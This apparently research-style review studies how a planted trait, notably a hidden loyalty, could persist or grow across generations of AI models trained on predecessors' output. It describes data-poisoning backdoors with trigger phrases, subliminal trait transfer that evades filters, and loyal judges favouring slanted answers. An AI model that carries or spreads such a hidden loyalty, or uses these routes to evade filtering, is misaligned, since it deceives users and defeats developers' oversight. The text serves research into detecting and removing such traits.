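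Curation is also related to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which raises a model's reward while penalising departures from the starting model. With very large *K*, *t* rounds of curation produce the same model as one run of that method with a penalty of 1/*t*, so the penalty for ten rounds is a tenth of that for one. Continued DPO also weakens the penalty, by updating its reference model. Curation weakens it through the training data alone, so restarting from the base model gives no protection if the successor learns its training set thoroughly.

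### Graders who disagree

More than one set of preferences usually shapes a lineage of models. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, model a company that chooses which outputs to train on and a public that then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share. If the company and the public share some favourite outputs, successive models end up producing only those. If they share none, the company determines which outputs survive, and the public's choices matter only among those. They also prove that when the two parties' favourites differ, no procedure of this kind can at once preserve outputs that only one party likes, give both parties equal influence and reach the same result from every starting model.

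The company's priority is hard to derive from the selection rule alone. With large pools, the company's choice multiplies an output's odds by one factor and the public's choice multiplies them by another. The product is the same in either order, so going first shouldn't matter unless the company also selects more strongly or the public's choices make up little of the training data. The paper's test on GPT-2 doesn't settle this, because the paper gives the company's preferred length as 1 to 3 words in one place and 3 to 4 in another. The company preferred shorter texts than the public did, and the length converged to around four words, which matches the company's preference only if the second range is correct.

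In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) change how the preferences combine. The developer picks each output using one of two rewards chosen at random, the first with probability *q* and the second otherwise. Each reward fills its own part of the training set, so the effects add instead of multiplying. If the two rewards favour completely different outputs, the share of outputs that the first reward favours settles at *q*, and the model keeps both kinds indefinitely without any human data.

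A minority preference can still lose if the rewards overlap. Suppose there are two kinds of output, and each reward favours its own kind by ten to one. Under the large-pool rule, the first kind survives only if its reward is used for more than about 9% of the picks. With 30% of the picks, the first kind settles at 26% of outputs, and with 5% it disappears. If each reward instead favours its own kind by a hundred to one, 5% of the picks will sustain the first kind at about 4% of outputs.

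A hidden loyalty would more likely face graders who don't notice it than graders who dislike it, which would make it much easier for the loyalty to spread. Say a loyal grader with *w* = 3 makes 5% of the picks, and the other graders treat loyal and neutral answers alike. The overall *w* for a rare loyalty is then 0.05 × 3 + 0.95, or 1.1. With perfect copying, even this small advantage makes the loyalty grow towards 100%, because nothing counteracts it. With ρ = 0.9, the advantage is slightly too small for the loyalty to grow.

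### A grader who is wrong

Graders make mistakes even when they all have the same goal. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a verifier that accepts or rejects each synthetic example based on a rough estimate of the right answer. They prove their results for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. In this setting, the verifier accepts any example within a certain distance of what its estimate of the true relationship predicts.

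A single-number example shows why the loop helps at first and then goes too far. Suppose the true value is 10, the model's estimate is 7 and the verifier's target is 11. The model generates numbers scattered around 7, and the verifier accepts those close enough to 11. The accepted numbers average more than 7, so the next model, trained on them, has a higher estimate. Over several rounds the estimate rises past the true value to 11, where it stops because the verifier rejects equally on both sides.

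Yi and colleagues prove that the chain converges to the verifier's central belief (the "knowledge center"). A stricter verifier changes how quickly the chain converges but not where it converges. In a test with handwritten digits, they trained an image model on only 500 real examples and then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits became clearer with a verifier but degraded badly without one. The researchers report that further tests, including one in which a 135-million-parameter language model summarised news articles, fit the theory.

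In this model, the verifier completely overrides the seed model. A neutral verifier would eventually remove a planted loyalty, and a loyal one would instil loyalty in a lineage that started clean. However, Yi and colleagues' verifier assesses everything the model estimates, while a real grader might check only whether an answer is correct and polite. For anything the grader doesn't check, Ferbach and colleagues' result is the better guide, and the seed model still matters.

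### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best real example of a reward that spread a trait through successive models is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, though these increases didn't seem alarming at the time. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include both words in a check of its verbal tics.

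The creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found them concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT offered at the time. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as other responses. Part of the difference arose because Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language.

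Training explains at least some of the rest. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style. Its staff compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the data sets they audited, the reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. Rewarding playfulness had unintentionally rewarded goblins too, much as selecting pictures by a classifier's confidence also favoured some classes.

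The 76.2% is a share of data sets, not the size of the advantage, so it can't be used to calculate *w*. The advantage could have been tiny, because reinforcement learning selects at every update rather than once per generation. A 0.1% advantage per update compounds to a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 updates, which would be enough to produce a rise of about 175%.

The reward applied only to Nerdy answers, but as creature words became more common in those samples during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, the model then produces the tic more often, and developers use its answers as examples for supervised finetuning. A search of the finetuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons,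 trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

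OpenAI's own account doesn't establish how much of this was inherited from one model to the next, because it includes no controlled comparison, such as a GPT-5.5 trained without the reused answers or one trained without the reward. GPT-5.5 may have learned the habit from its predecessors' text, from a reward still in place when its training began, or from both. Counts from live traffic also depend on what users ask for, and users who have heard about the goblins may well ask for more of them. The evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality is stronger, since OpenAI tracked both kinds of sample over the same training.

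Frequent mentions of goblins are also about as easy to find as any trait, since a text search is enough. OpenAI still took several months and several releases to trace the cause. A reward that slightly favoured one company's products would leave no distinctive word to search for.

### Whether model judges favour their own kind

The mathematical results above assume that the graders' preferences stay fixed across generations. But the grader may be the predecessor of the model in training, in which case the trait and the preference for it could come from the same source.

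Many model judges favour their own writing, a tendency called *self-preference*. A naive measurement exaggerates it, because a strong model that rates its own answers highly may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with more reliable "gold" judgments of the same answers. Similarly, in the medical evaluation in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect.

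Self-preference varies widely between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) controls for quality and finds self-preference in the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly any in two earlier Claude models. It also finds that Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *UDA* (2025) compares judges with one another on a set of difficult prompts and reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90%. These are mostly older models, so the figures are a poor guide to any particular judge in use now.

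For a lineage, it matters more whether judges favour related models. The GPT and Claude judges in *Play Favorites* gave higher scores to other models from their families, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Judges in the medical evaluation also favoured their families, but that calculation includes each judge's assessment of its own answer, so the result may only reflect self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, finds a positive bias in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. Twelve coin tosses would give at least nine heads about 7% of the time, so this is only suggestive. One older judge, LLaVA-1.5-13B, also tended to favour its successors.

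*Preference Leakage* (2025) comes closest to the situation in a chain. It finds that a judge favours students trained on synthetic data from the judge itself, from an ancestor or descendant of the judge, or from another model in its family. A predecessor that wrote its successor's training data would therefore probably judge that successor leniently.

Judges may give their own outputs higher scores because they find that text more predictable. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that connects self-preference to perplexity. Predictability would also explain why the preference extends to a model's relatives.

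### What a loyal judge would need

A judge that favours its own style doesn't necessarily favour loyal answers. If one model wrote all the candidate answers, they share that style whether or not they are loyal, and self-preference gives *w* = 1. Self-preference can matter when the candidates come from several models. Suppose half come from a loyal model that slants 40% of its answers and half from a neutral one, and 60% of the answers the judge keeps are the loyal model's. The share of slanted answers rises from 20% to 24%, a *w* of about 1.26. Even if the judge rejects every answer from the neutral model, the share can't rise above the loyal model's own 40%. Self-preference can therefore protect a loyal model's answers from dilution, but it can't make the next model more loyal than the last.

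For selection to favour a loyalty, the judge has to score loyal answers higher than equally good neutral ones. The candidate answers must also differ in loyalty on questions where the judge's bias applies, and the judge's other criteria must not cancel out the advantage. A loyalty might not show up in grading, because a model trained to slant its advice to users may behave differently when comparing two answers.

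Over several generations, the successor must inherit the bias as a judge as well as a writer. This creates a tipping point that doesn't exist with a fixed judge. Suppose a judge's bias is proportional to its own loyalty, so that *w* = 1 + 2*p*, and copying retains 90%. Loyalty that starts below about 6% then fades, because a model with little loyalty judges with little bias. Loyalty that starts above 6% grows until it reaches about 84%. Replacing the judge with a clean model removes this feedback, although the loyalty already in the writer may take many generations to fade.

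### Experiments with biased judges

Two studies test whether a judge can pass on a preference when none of the answers it grades shows that preference. This is a form of *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a trait from data that neither mention nor show it.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. Instructions told the judge that it loved a certain animal, and the researchers measured how much more probable each sequence became under those instructions than under neutral ones. They trained the student to favour the sequence with the largest increase, then asked it to name its favourite animal from a list. As a comparison, they trained other students on the same choices in reverse. The table gives the gap between the two kinds of student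 in their preference for the judge's animal, after one and two rounds:

| Animal | SFT, round 1 → round 2 | DPO, round 1 → round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 → 1.92 | 13.34 → 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 → 3.72 | 13.24 → 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 → 1.92 | 1.36 → 0.18 |

The abstract's claim that the trait strengthens over successive rounds holds only under SFT. Part of that growth came from the reversed students moving further away. Measured against a control, the cat preference of the students trained in the normal direction went from 0.90 to 0.89. Two rounds are also too few to establish a trend.

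The method also isolates the bias much more cleanly than a real developer would, because subtracting the neutral score removes almost everything else that affects the judge's score. When the researchers instead asked the judge which of two sequences it preferred, as developers usually do, the effect was much weaker and often in the wrong direction. With a judge that had only the instructions, the reversed students preferred the judge's animal more often than the normal students did for all three animals.

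Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, kept the judge's full score. They used group relative policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training increases the likelihood of those that score above the group's average. The students were small Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and they wrote only numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's original model that had been instructed or finetuned to love a particular animal, and it scored each text by the probability it assigned to it. Each student had a twin whose judge loved a different animal.

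Of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, text type and animals, 18 showed a reliable shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically making the twins' relative probabilities for the two animals differ by about 7%. Only two combinations showed any change in the animals that students named in sampled answers, and neither change was statistically reliable. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed, which is good evidence that the judges' preferences caused it.

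The direction of the shift was partly accidental. In a further test with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive replies, six of twelve combinations showed a reliable shift at the end of training, and two of those shifts went against the judge's preference. Some judges also moved the student towards an animal they had been told they hated. The result depended on whether the judge's quirks happened to align with the way the student learns, and this alignment depended on the two being nearly the same model. Kim and Choi detected no reliable transfer with judges from the other model family or judges with 8 billion parameters. A predecessor might meet this condition when judging a successor built on the same base model, but probably wouldn't if the successor had an entirely new base model.

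Neither study had the judge choose between openly slanted and neutral answers, and neither made the student the next judge. Openly slanted answers should be easier to select for, because a judge built on any model can reward a slant it can recognize. A complete test would have a loyal model compare equally good answers from a clean model, train a successor on the winners, and use that successor as the next judge. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The comparison step alone requires no training beyond that of the loyal model, and it would give a first estimate of *w* for a hidden loyalty.

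## Mixing model output with human text

In most of the experiments described so far, each generation trained only on its predecessor's output. Companies seldom do that, because they also have older data and human-written text. How they use this data can affect a planted trait more than how faithfully each model copies its predecessor.

A developer can *replace* its data, so that each generation trains only on the latest model's output. It can *accumulate* data, adding each model's output to the existing data. Or it can discard the old data and mix *fresh* human text into every round. The *synthetic share*, α, is the fraction of a generation's training data that models wrote. Under replacement α is 100%, under accumulation it rises towards 100%, and with fresh human text it stays at the level the developer sets.

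Researchers have compared these regimes mainly to find out when model collapse happens. Their findings apply only partly to planted traits, because a mixture can keep a model's writing varied and accurate while leaving the trait unchanged.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pretrained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. The next model started from random weights and trained either on the new stories alone or on those plus all the earlier ones. When models trained only on the new stories, the error on held-out stories rose over the generations, and by the eighth a 125-million-parameter model was producing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When they also trained on the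 earlier stories, the error stayed level or fell.

Accumulation also gives later models more text, which might have explained the difference. The researchers therefore ran a version that discarded the old data but had the latest model write increasingly large data sets to match the size of the accumulated ones. Quality still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories helped.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic. Accumulation preserved them just as well as it would have preserved human writing. In a parallel test with pictures of faces, however, error still rose slowly under accumulation, and glasses and accessories disappeared from the generated faces.

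Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the mathematics for linear regression. Let *E* be the error of the first model, which trained on real data only. The error of the *n*th model is then

replacement: *E* × *n*

accumulation: *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error has grown tenfold under replacement and by 55% under accumulation. When the data sets keep growing but are purely synthetic, the error has roughly tripled by then and continues to grow with the logarithm of *n*.

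The squares appear because the earlier batches dilute each new one. When the tenth batch is added, it makes up a tenth of the data, so its random noise moves the fitted line a tenth as far as it would alone. The test error is the square of that distance, so the noise contributes a hundredth of the error it would alone.

The first term in the sum is 1, though, and it never shrinks. If the original batch happened to give a slightly wrong slope, the first model reproduces that slope in its output, and every later model inherits the error in full. Accumulation stops new errors from piling up but doesn't correct those present at the start, and it likewise doesn't remove a trait that entered with an early batch.

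### How much model-written text does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They found that synthetic text can do harm even when it makes up only 1% of the training data. For linear regression with plenty of data, their result is approximately

test error = σ² × *d*/*n* + α² × *c*²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, *d* is the number of input variables and *n* is the number of examples. *c*² is the average squared difference between the answers a model would learn from the synthetic data and from the real data. More data shrinks only the first term. The second term arises because a model fitted to the mixture learns a relationship that lies a fraction α of the way from the real one to the synthetic one.

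A synthetic share of 1% does little harm until the training set is very large. If σ² and *c*² are both 1, that share puts a floor of 0.0001 under the error, and the ordinary error falls to that level only with 10,000 examples per input variable. At a share of 10%, the floor is 0.01, which the ordinary error reaches with 100 examples per variable. "Collapse" in this paper means that extra data eventually stop helping, which is much milder than a model writing nonsense. The researchers saw such plateaus in networks that read handwritten digits. In their GPT-2 experiments, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement, and the researchers expected a plateau later.

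The two results also rest on different assumptions about the synthetic data. As Barzilai and Shamir point out, Dohmatob and colleagues consider a single round of training, with synthetic data from a source with a fixed error. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' chains, the synthetic data come from a model that learned from good data, so their errors start out small.

*Position* (2025), a paper about the meaning of "model collapse", argues for the more optimistic view that under accumulation a model's error will probably stay bounded even as the human share of the internet approaches zero, though in some cases only if the volume of AI text doesn't grow too fast. Barzilai and Shamir prove something similar for *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing whichever model makes the training data most probable. If each batch is large enough, their bound on the last model's error doesn't depend on how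 many generations came before it. The required batch size grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of generations. The proof assumes that the models are mathematically smooth and that those available to training include a correct one.

The pessimistic assumption seems to fit a planted trait better, because a loyal model's answers differ from human text in a consistent direction, and collecting more of them doesn't average the slant away. But under the same formula, the damage appears to be proportional to the loyal model's share of the data. If 1% of the data comes from that model, the fit moves 1% of the way towards its slant.

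Developers' use of synthetic text depends on whether it improves their models, and in moderation it often does. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of training data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached a given level of accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained only on ordinary pages. Training only on rephrased pages did not produce this speed-up.

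Training on "textbooks" invented by a model was riskier. For models with a billion parameters, a mix of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text began to beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two-thirds textbooks did worse. High shares of synthetic text also hurt larger models more.

Kang and colleagues estimate that training data works well when around 30% of it is rephrased text. The figure might be lower with a cleaner collection, because their ordinary pages were unfiltered and a rewriting model could improve them a lot. They studied one round of training and measured how well models predicted text from many sources. That measure would barely change if, for example, the rewriting model had softened every criticism of one politician.

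### What mixing does to a trait

The figures in this part are illustrative calculations, not published results. They assume that a model shows a trait exactly as often as its training data does, so neither the base model's existing tendencies nor the sampling settings change how often the trait appears.

With fresh human text in every round and no old data, the rate in the next generation is

*p*ₙ₊₁ = α × *p*ₙ + (1 − α) × *h*

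where *h* is the rate in human text. For a loyalty to an obscure official, *h* is practically zero, and α simply becomes the retention factor. If half of each data set is fresh human text, a seed model that always shows the trait has successors at 50%, 25% and 12.5%, and the tenth is at 0.1%. If only a tenth is human, the tenth successor still shows it 35% of the time. A familiar trait, one that people's writing also shows, moves towards the human level at the same speed.

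This arithmetic also came close to the political leanings in Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 chains that kept some human articles.

With accumulation, by contrast, the trait holds at its initial share of the data. Suppose a developer has one batch of human text without the trait and adds an equal batch from a seed model that always shows it. Half the data now shows the trait, so the first successor shows it 50% of the time. Adding that successor's output keeps the average at 50%, as does adding each later batch. By the tenth successor, only one batch in 11 is human, but the model still shows the trait 50% of the time. If the developer had started with 99 human batches instead of one, the trait would have stayed at 1%.

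Imperfect copying makes the trait fade under accumulation, but slowly. If each model shows the trait at ρ times the rate in its data, every new batch is a little below the average and pulls it down. But the hundredth batch is only a hundredth of the data, so it can't pull very hard. The rate in the data therefore falls roughly in proportion to

(number of batches)^−(1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.9, ten times as many batches reduce the trait by only about a fifth. Under replacement, by contrast, every generation costs a full 10%. The table gives the rate in the models' outputs, starting from a seed model at 100%:

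| Training data | Trait that copying retains | 1st successor | 10th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Latest model's output only | 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| Everything so far, with one human batch | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everything so far, with one human batch | 90% | 45% | 39% | 31% |
| Everything so far, with later batches half human | 100% | 50% | 22% | 7% |
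| No old data, half fresh human text | 100% | 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

Accumulation is the standard remedy for collapse, but over many generations it is the worst of these regimes for removing a trait that copying slightly erodes. If the seed model's batch stays in the data, the trait falls only from 50% to 22% in ten generations, even when every later batch is half human text. Discarding old model output while keeping old human text would help both to prevent collapse and to remove the trait, if the developer can tell the two kinds of text apart.

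That is getting harder for text from the web, where the Pew researchers' detector flagged over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Suppose a developer takes half its data from its latest model and half from recent web pages it believes are human. If a third of those pages also came from the lineage, the real α would be 67% rather than 50%. This is an extreme case, because the flagged pages come from many companies' models, and text from an unrelated model without the trait dilutes the trait as well as human text does.

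### When every generation adds a little

Suppose now that each model shows the trait slightly more often than its data do, by δ percentage points. Sharpening could cause this. With fresh human text in each round, the excess doesn't grow forever, because the human text removes part of it every time. If a model's output is *g* points above the human level, the next data set is α × *g* points above it, and the next model adds δ. The two effects balance when

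*g* = α × *g* + δ, or *g* = δ/(1 − α)

The training data then settle αδ/(1 − α) above the human level, and the model's output is δ higher still. The excess in the data is δ when half the text is human and 9δ when only a tenth is. If each model exaggerates the trait by 2 points, for example, the data settle 2 points above the human level with half human text and 18 points above it with a tenth.

*Data Feedback Loops*, which the discussion of social bias introduced for its image-tagging example, contains a theorem with the same limit. In Taori and Hashimoto's loop, the data set grows each round by *m* examples that people labelled and *k* that the latest model labelled. If no model ever exceeds the bias of its training data by more than δ, they prove that the total increase in the models' bias is at most

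δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

Since *k*/(*m* + *k*) is the synthetic share α of the new data, this is again δ/(1 − α). The proof also caps the excess bias in the training data at δ × *k*/*m*, which equals αδ/(1 − α). Because old data stay in this loop, the bias approaches the same limit more slowly.

They tested the theorem on three tasks. One used an image classifier whose training images were 50% dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by 0.3% when the model labelled half of each new batch, and by 0.8% when it labelled 80%. Both increases were within the limit.

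The second task shows that human data give little protection when δ is large. The pictures showed activities that the data set associates with women. About 70% of their labels were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was 20 points. At a synthetic share of 50%, the theorem allows an increase of 40 points, which would take the rate past 100%, so it sets no useful limit here. The observed rate reached 95% in 16 rounds with half of the new labels coming from people, and 97% when the model supplied 80% of them.

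In the third task, GPT-2 completed sentences, and its completions made up 80% of the new text. The researchers restarted from the original weights each round. With nucleus sampling, the share of toxic completions began and ended at 14.5%, and the number of quotation marks per completion, a rough measure of repetitive text, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, the number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. This exceeded the predicted limit, perhaps because the researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone and later models exaggerated more.

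Deliberately overfitting the model made beam search much more stable, because a model that has memorised its training data tends to reproduce the proportions in that data. But overfitting also raised the model's perplexity on new text from 32 to 599, which is too high for practical use.

### When selection favours the trait

A constant push of δ keeps a trait above the human level at any synthetic share. Selection is different because it multiplies what is already there. If a grader keeps model-written answers with the trait *w* times as often as answers without it, and the human text never shows the trait, the rule for selection becomes

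*p*ₙ₊₁ = α × ρ × *w* × *p*ₙ / (1 + (*w* − 1) × *p*ₙ)

A rare trait then grows only if αρ*w* is greater than 1. If it does grow, it settles at (αρ*w* − 1)/(*w* − 1). These are also calculations rather than experimental results. The table assumes perfect copying, with ρ = 1:

| *w* | Fresh human text that stops the growth | Long-run rate at α = 0.9 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
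| 1.5 | 33% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 85% | 25% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 44% | 22% |

When selection is weak, a small share of fresh human text can stop a trait from spreading. In the example of a loyal grader who makes 5% of the picks, *w* was 1.1. That is enough for the trait to eventually take over a purely synthetic lineage, but a little over 9% fresh human text would stop it. At *w* = 3, the share needed rises to two thirds. With only half human text, a trait that starts at 1% reaches 18% after ten generations and continues to rise towards 25%. With 70% human text (α = 0.3), it falls to 0.3% over the same period.

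These figures assume that the grader judges only the model-written answers. If it also filters the human text, it removes some of the material that was diluting the trait. The threshold for a rare trait doesn't change, but at *w* = 3 and α = 0.5 the trait settles at 50% instead of 25%. Keeping old data doesn't change the threshold either, but the trait grows or fades more slowly.

### Whether the share or the number of examples matters

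Experiments with poisoned data suggest that, for some traits, the influence of model output does not fall in proportion as human text is added. The calculations above all assume that it does, so that twice as much human text halves the influence.

The 250-document figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pretrained 72 models of four sizes, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The trigger made models of every size produce gibberish when the data contained 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

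The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text, but the attack worked practically as well on it. If the trait had depended on its share of the data, the attack should have been far weaker on the largest model.

The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The number of poisoned texts the model had seen predicted the attack's success, whatever the share. The number also mattered more than the share when they finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Lamerton and Roger likewise found that the narrow loyalty they had planted persisted when they cut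 its share of the data from 12.5% to 3.125%, though they kept the number of loyal examples roughly constant.

Part of the explanation is probably that every text containing the trigger phrase was poisoned in all of Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. Adding more ordinary documents would not show the model how to continue normally after that phrase. The proportional calculation may still work if α counts only the text that bears on the trait.

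Nearly every human news article offers evidence about how articles lean politically, but much less human text bears on loyalty to an obscure official. Suppose half of a training set is human, but only 1,000 texts mention the official, and the predecessor wrote 950 of them. For this loyalty, α (the predecessor's share of the relevant texts) is 0.95 rather than 0.5. After ten generations with the same mix, 60% of the loyalty would remain instead of 0.1%.

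This explanation is incomplete, because α in that sense was also 100% in the runs with 100 poisoned documents, and those failed. A model seems to need some minimum number of examples before it picks up a behaviour at all. The Beta-binomial learner predicts a similar effect, because its prior acts as a fixed number of imaginary examples weighed against the real ones, but it predicts a gradual change. If the prior were worth 100 examples, 100 real ones would already give half the full effect and 250 would give 71%.

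A threshold would change how a trait passes from one generation to the next. Suppose the predecessor writes 500,000 of a successor's million training texts, 1% of those 500,000 concern the principal, and 40% of that 1% are loyal, which makes 2,000 loyal examples. If 250 were enough to restore the loyalty to 40%, it would return to full strength in each generation instead of halving. To get below 250, the developer would have to cut the predecessor's share of the data from half to about 6%, and the loyalty would then disappear almost at once.

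The figure of 250 is almost certainly too low for a loyalty like this, because it comes from a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a crude response. Lamerton and Roger needed tens of thousands of conversations for theirs, and contrary examples in the human text would presumably raise the number further. So a subtle loyalty could disappear after one generation of training on a mixture that a simple backdoor would survive for many generations.

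The order of the data matters too. In the experiment with German, Souly and colleagues continued training on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor weakened slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, although every version of the backdoor had worked almost perfectly beforehand. So a developer who continues training a model on human text can't assume that an inherited trait will weaken in proportion to that text's share of the training data. Text on the questions where the trait shows should work better, but the developer has to know which questions those are to collect it.

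## Filtering the trait out of the training data

Human text only dilutes a trait, but a developer who can recognise the trait can delete the examples that show it before the next model trains on them. In the terms used earlier for rewards, this filter is selection with *w* below 1. If it removes 90% of the slanted answers and none of the others, *w* is 0.1, and a trait at 40% falls to about 6% of the training data. If each successor copies its data exactly and the developer filters every time, the trait falls to 0.7% and then 0.07% over the next two generations. A filter that removes only half of the slanted answers takes the trait from 40% to 25%, then 14%, then 8%. This assumes that the filter isn't itself a loyal model, which might let the slanted answers through.

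False alarms do little harm here, because wrongly deleting an example only makes the data set slightly smaller. OpenAI could drop training examples that mentioned goblins because a model can do without them. A developer worried about favouritism towards an obscure official could drop every text that names the official, and a successor restarted from a clean base model would then have only the base model's tendencies on the subject. Favouritism towards a famous company is harder to filter out, because much useful text mentions the company.

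A filter can miss part of a trait even when the trait is visible. It will probably catch the crudest examples and miss the subtle ones, so the next model learns the subtle version, and the same filter then catches less of the trait in that model's outputs. Filtering also changes only the data, so a successor that continues training from its predecessor's weights can still inherit the trait through them.

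Researchers have focused more on a harder case, subliminal learning, in which the student acquires the trait even after a filter removes every visible trace of it from the training data.

### Why a filter can miss a trait completely

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in *Nature* in 2026. In the standard experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and finetune a student model on the rest. The student then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than it did before. In these experiments, the trait passed to the student only if the two models shared a base model or already behaved very similarly.

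*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that also covers this condition. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. An instruction to love cats shifts the activations in roughly one direction, called a *steering vector*, whatever the model is writing about. The shift makes the model bring up cats when someone asks about animals, and it slightly changes which numbers the model picks when it continues a list. A student with the same base model can reproduce those number choices by learning the same shift, which also makes it like cats. A student with a different base model represents concepts differently, so learning the same number choices won't necessarily make it like cats.

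Two of their results support this. When they removed the shift from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the students picked up almost none of the preference. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model taught a copy of itself, the student named cats in 67.7% of its answers, up from 2.0%. But among students of four other sizes from the same family, the rate rose by less than 1 percentage point in three and fell by 3.7 points in the fourth.

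These teachers got their preference from an instruction, but a trait planted in a lineage has to be in the seed model's weights. When Blank and colleagues finetuned the teacher to prefer cats, rather than instructing it to, the students named cats 19.2% of the time. That is much lower than with an instructed teacher but still well above 2%.

### Ten generations of number sequences

A single student model can't show whether a trait that gets past a filter once will keep doing so. Ryan Vo and colleagues tested this in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, using restarted training and passing only numbers from each model to the next.

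Researchers planted a love of owls in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by finetuning it on 90 questions and answers. Every answer named the owl, even when the question was about what was on the model's mind. This seed model then continued 30,000 short lists of random numbers. A filter kept only the replies that consisted of digits, spaces and basic punctuation, and a fresh copy of Qwen trained on those replies. That copy generated the numbers for training the next copy, and the process continued to generation ten.

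Vo and colleagues ran three lineages like this. They tested each model on 20 questions that called for a choice of animal, asked each question three times, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. A human annotator judged 340 of the answers without seeing how each had been counted, and agreed every time.

All three seed models named the owl in every answer. The average rate fell to 55.6% in the first successors and to 21.1% by generation ten, when the three lineages were close together at 20%, 18% and 25%. The original Qwen never mentioned an owl in 300 answers, so the remaining 21.1% is inherited.

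The preference weakened far more in the first step than in any later one, with a retention factor of 0.56 compared with an average of 0.90 over the next nine. The first step also differed in that the seed model had learned its preference from text about owls, while every later model had learned it from numbers alone. The average retention factor kept rising across the later steps, from 0.86 between generations one and five to 0.93 between generations five and ten, though rates based on 60 answers per model are noisy.

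Vo and colleagues also looked inside the models with an *activation probe*. Planting the owl preference had shifted the seed models' activations away from the original Qwen's. For each lineage, they averaged the direction of this shift across the other two seed models. They then measured how far each student had moved from the original Qwen in that direction, as a fraction of how far its own seed model had moved. A control lineage that started from an untouched copy of Qwen barely moved in this direction.

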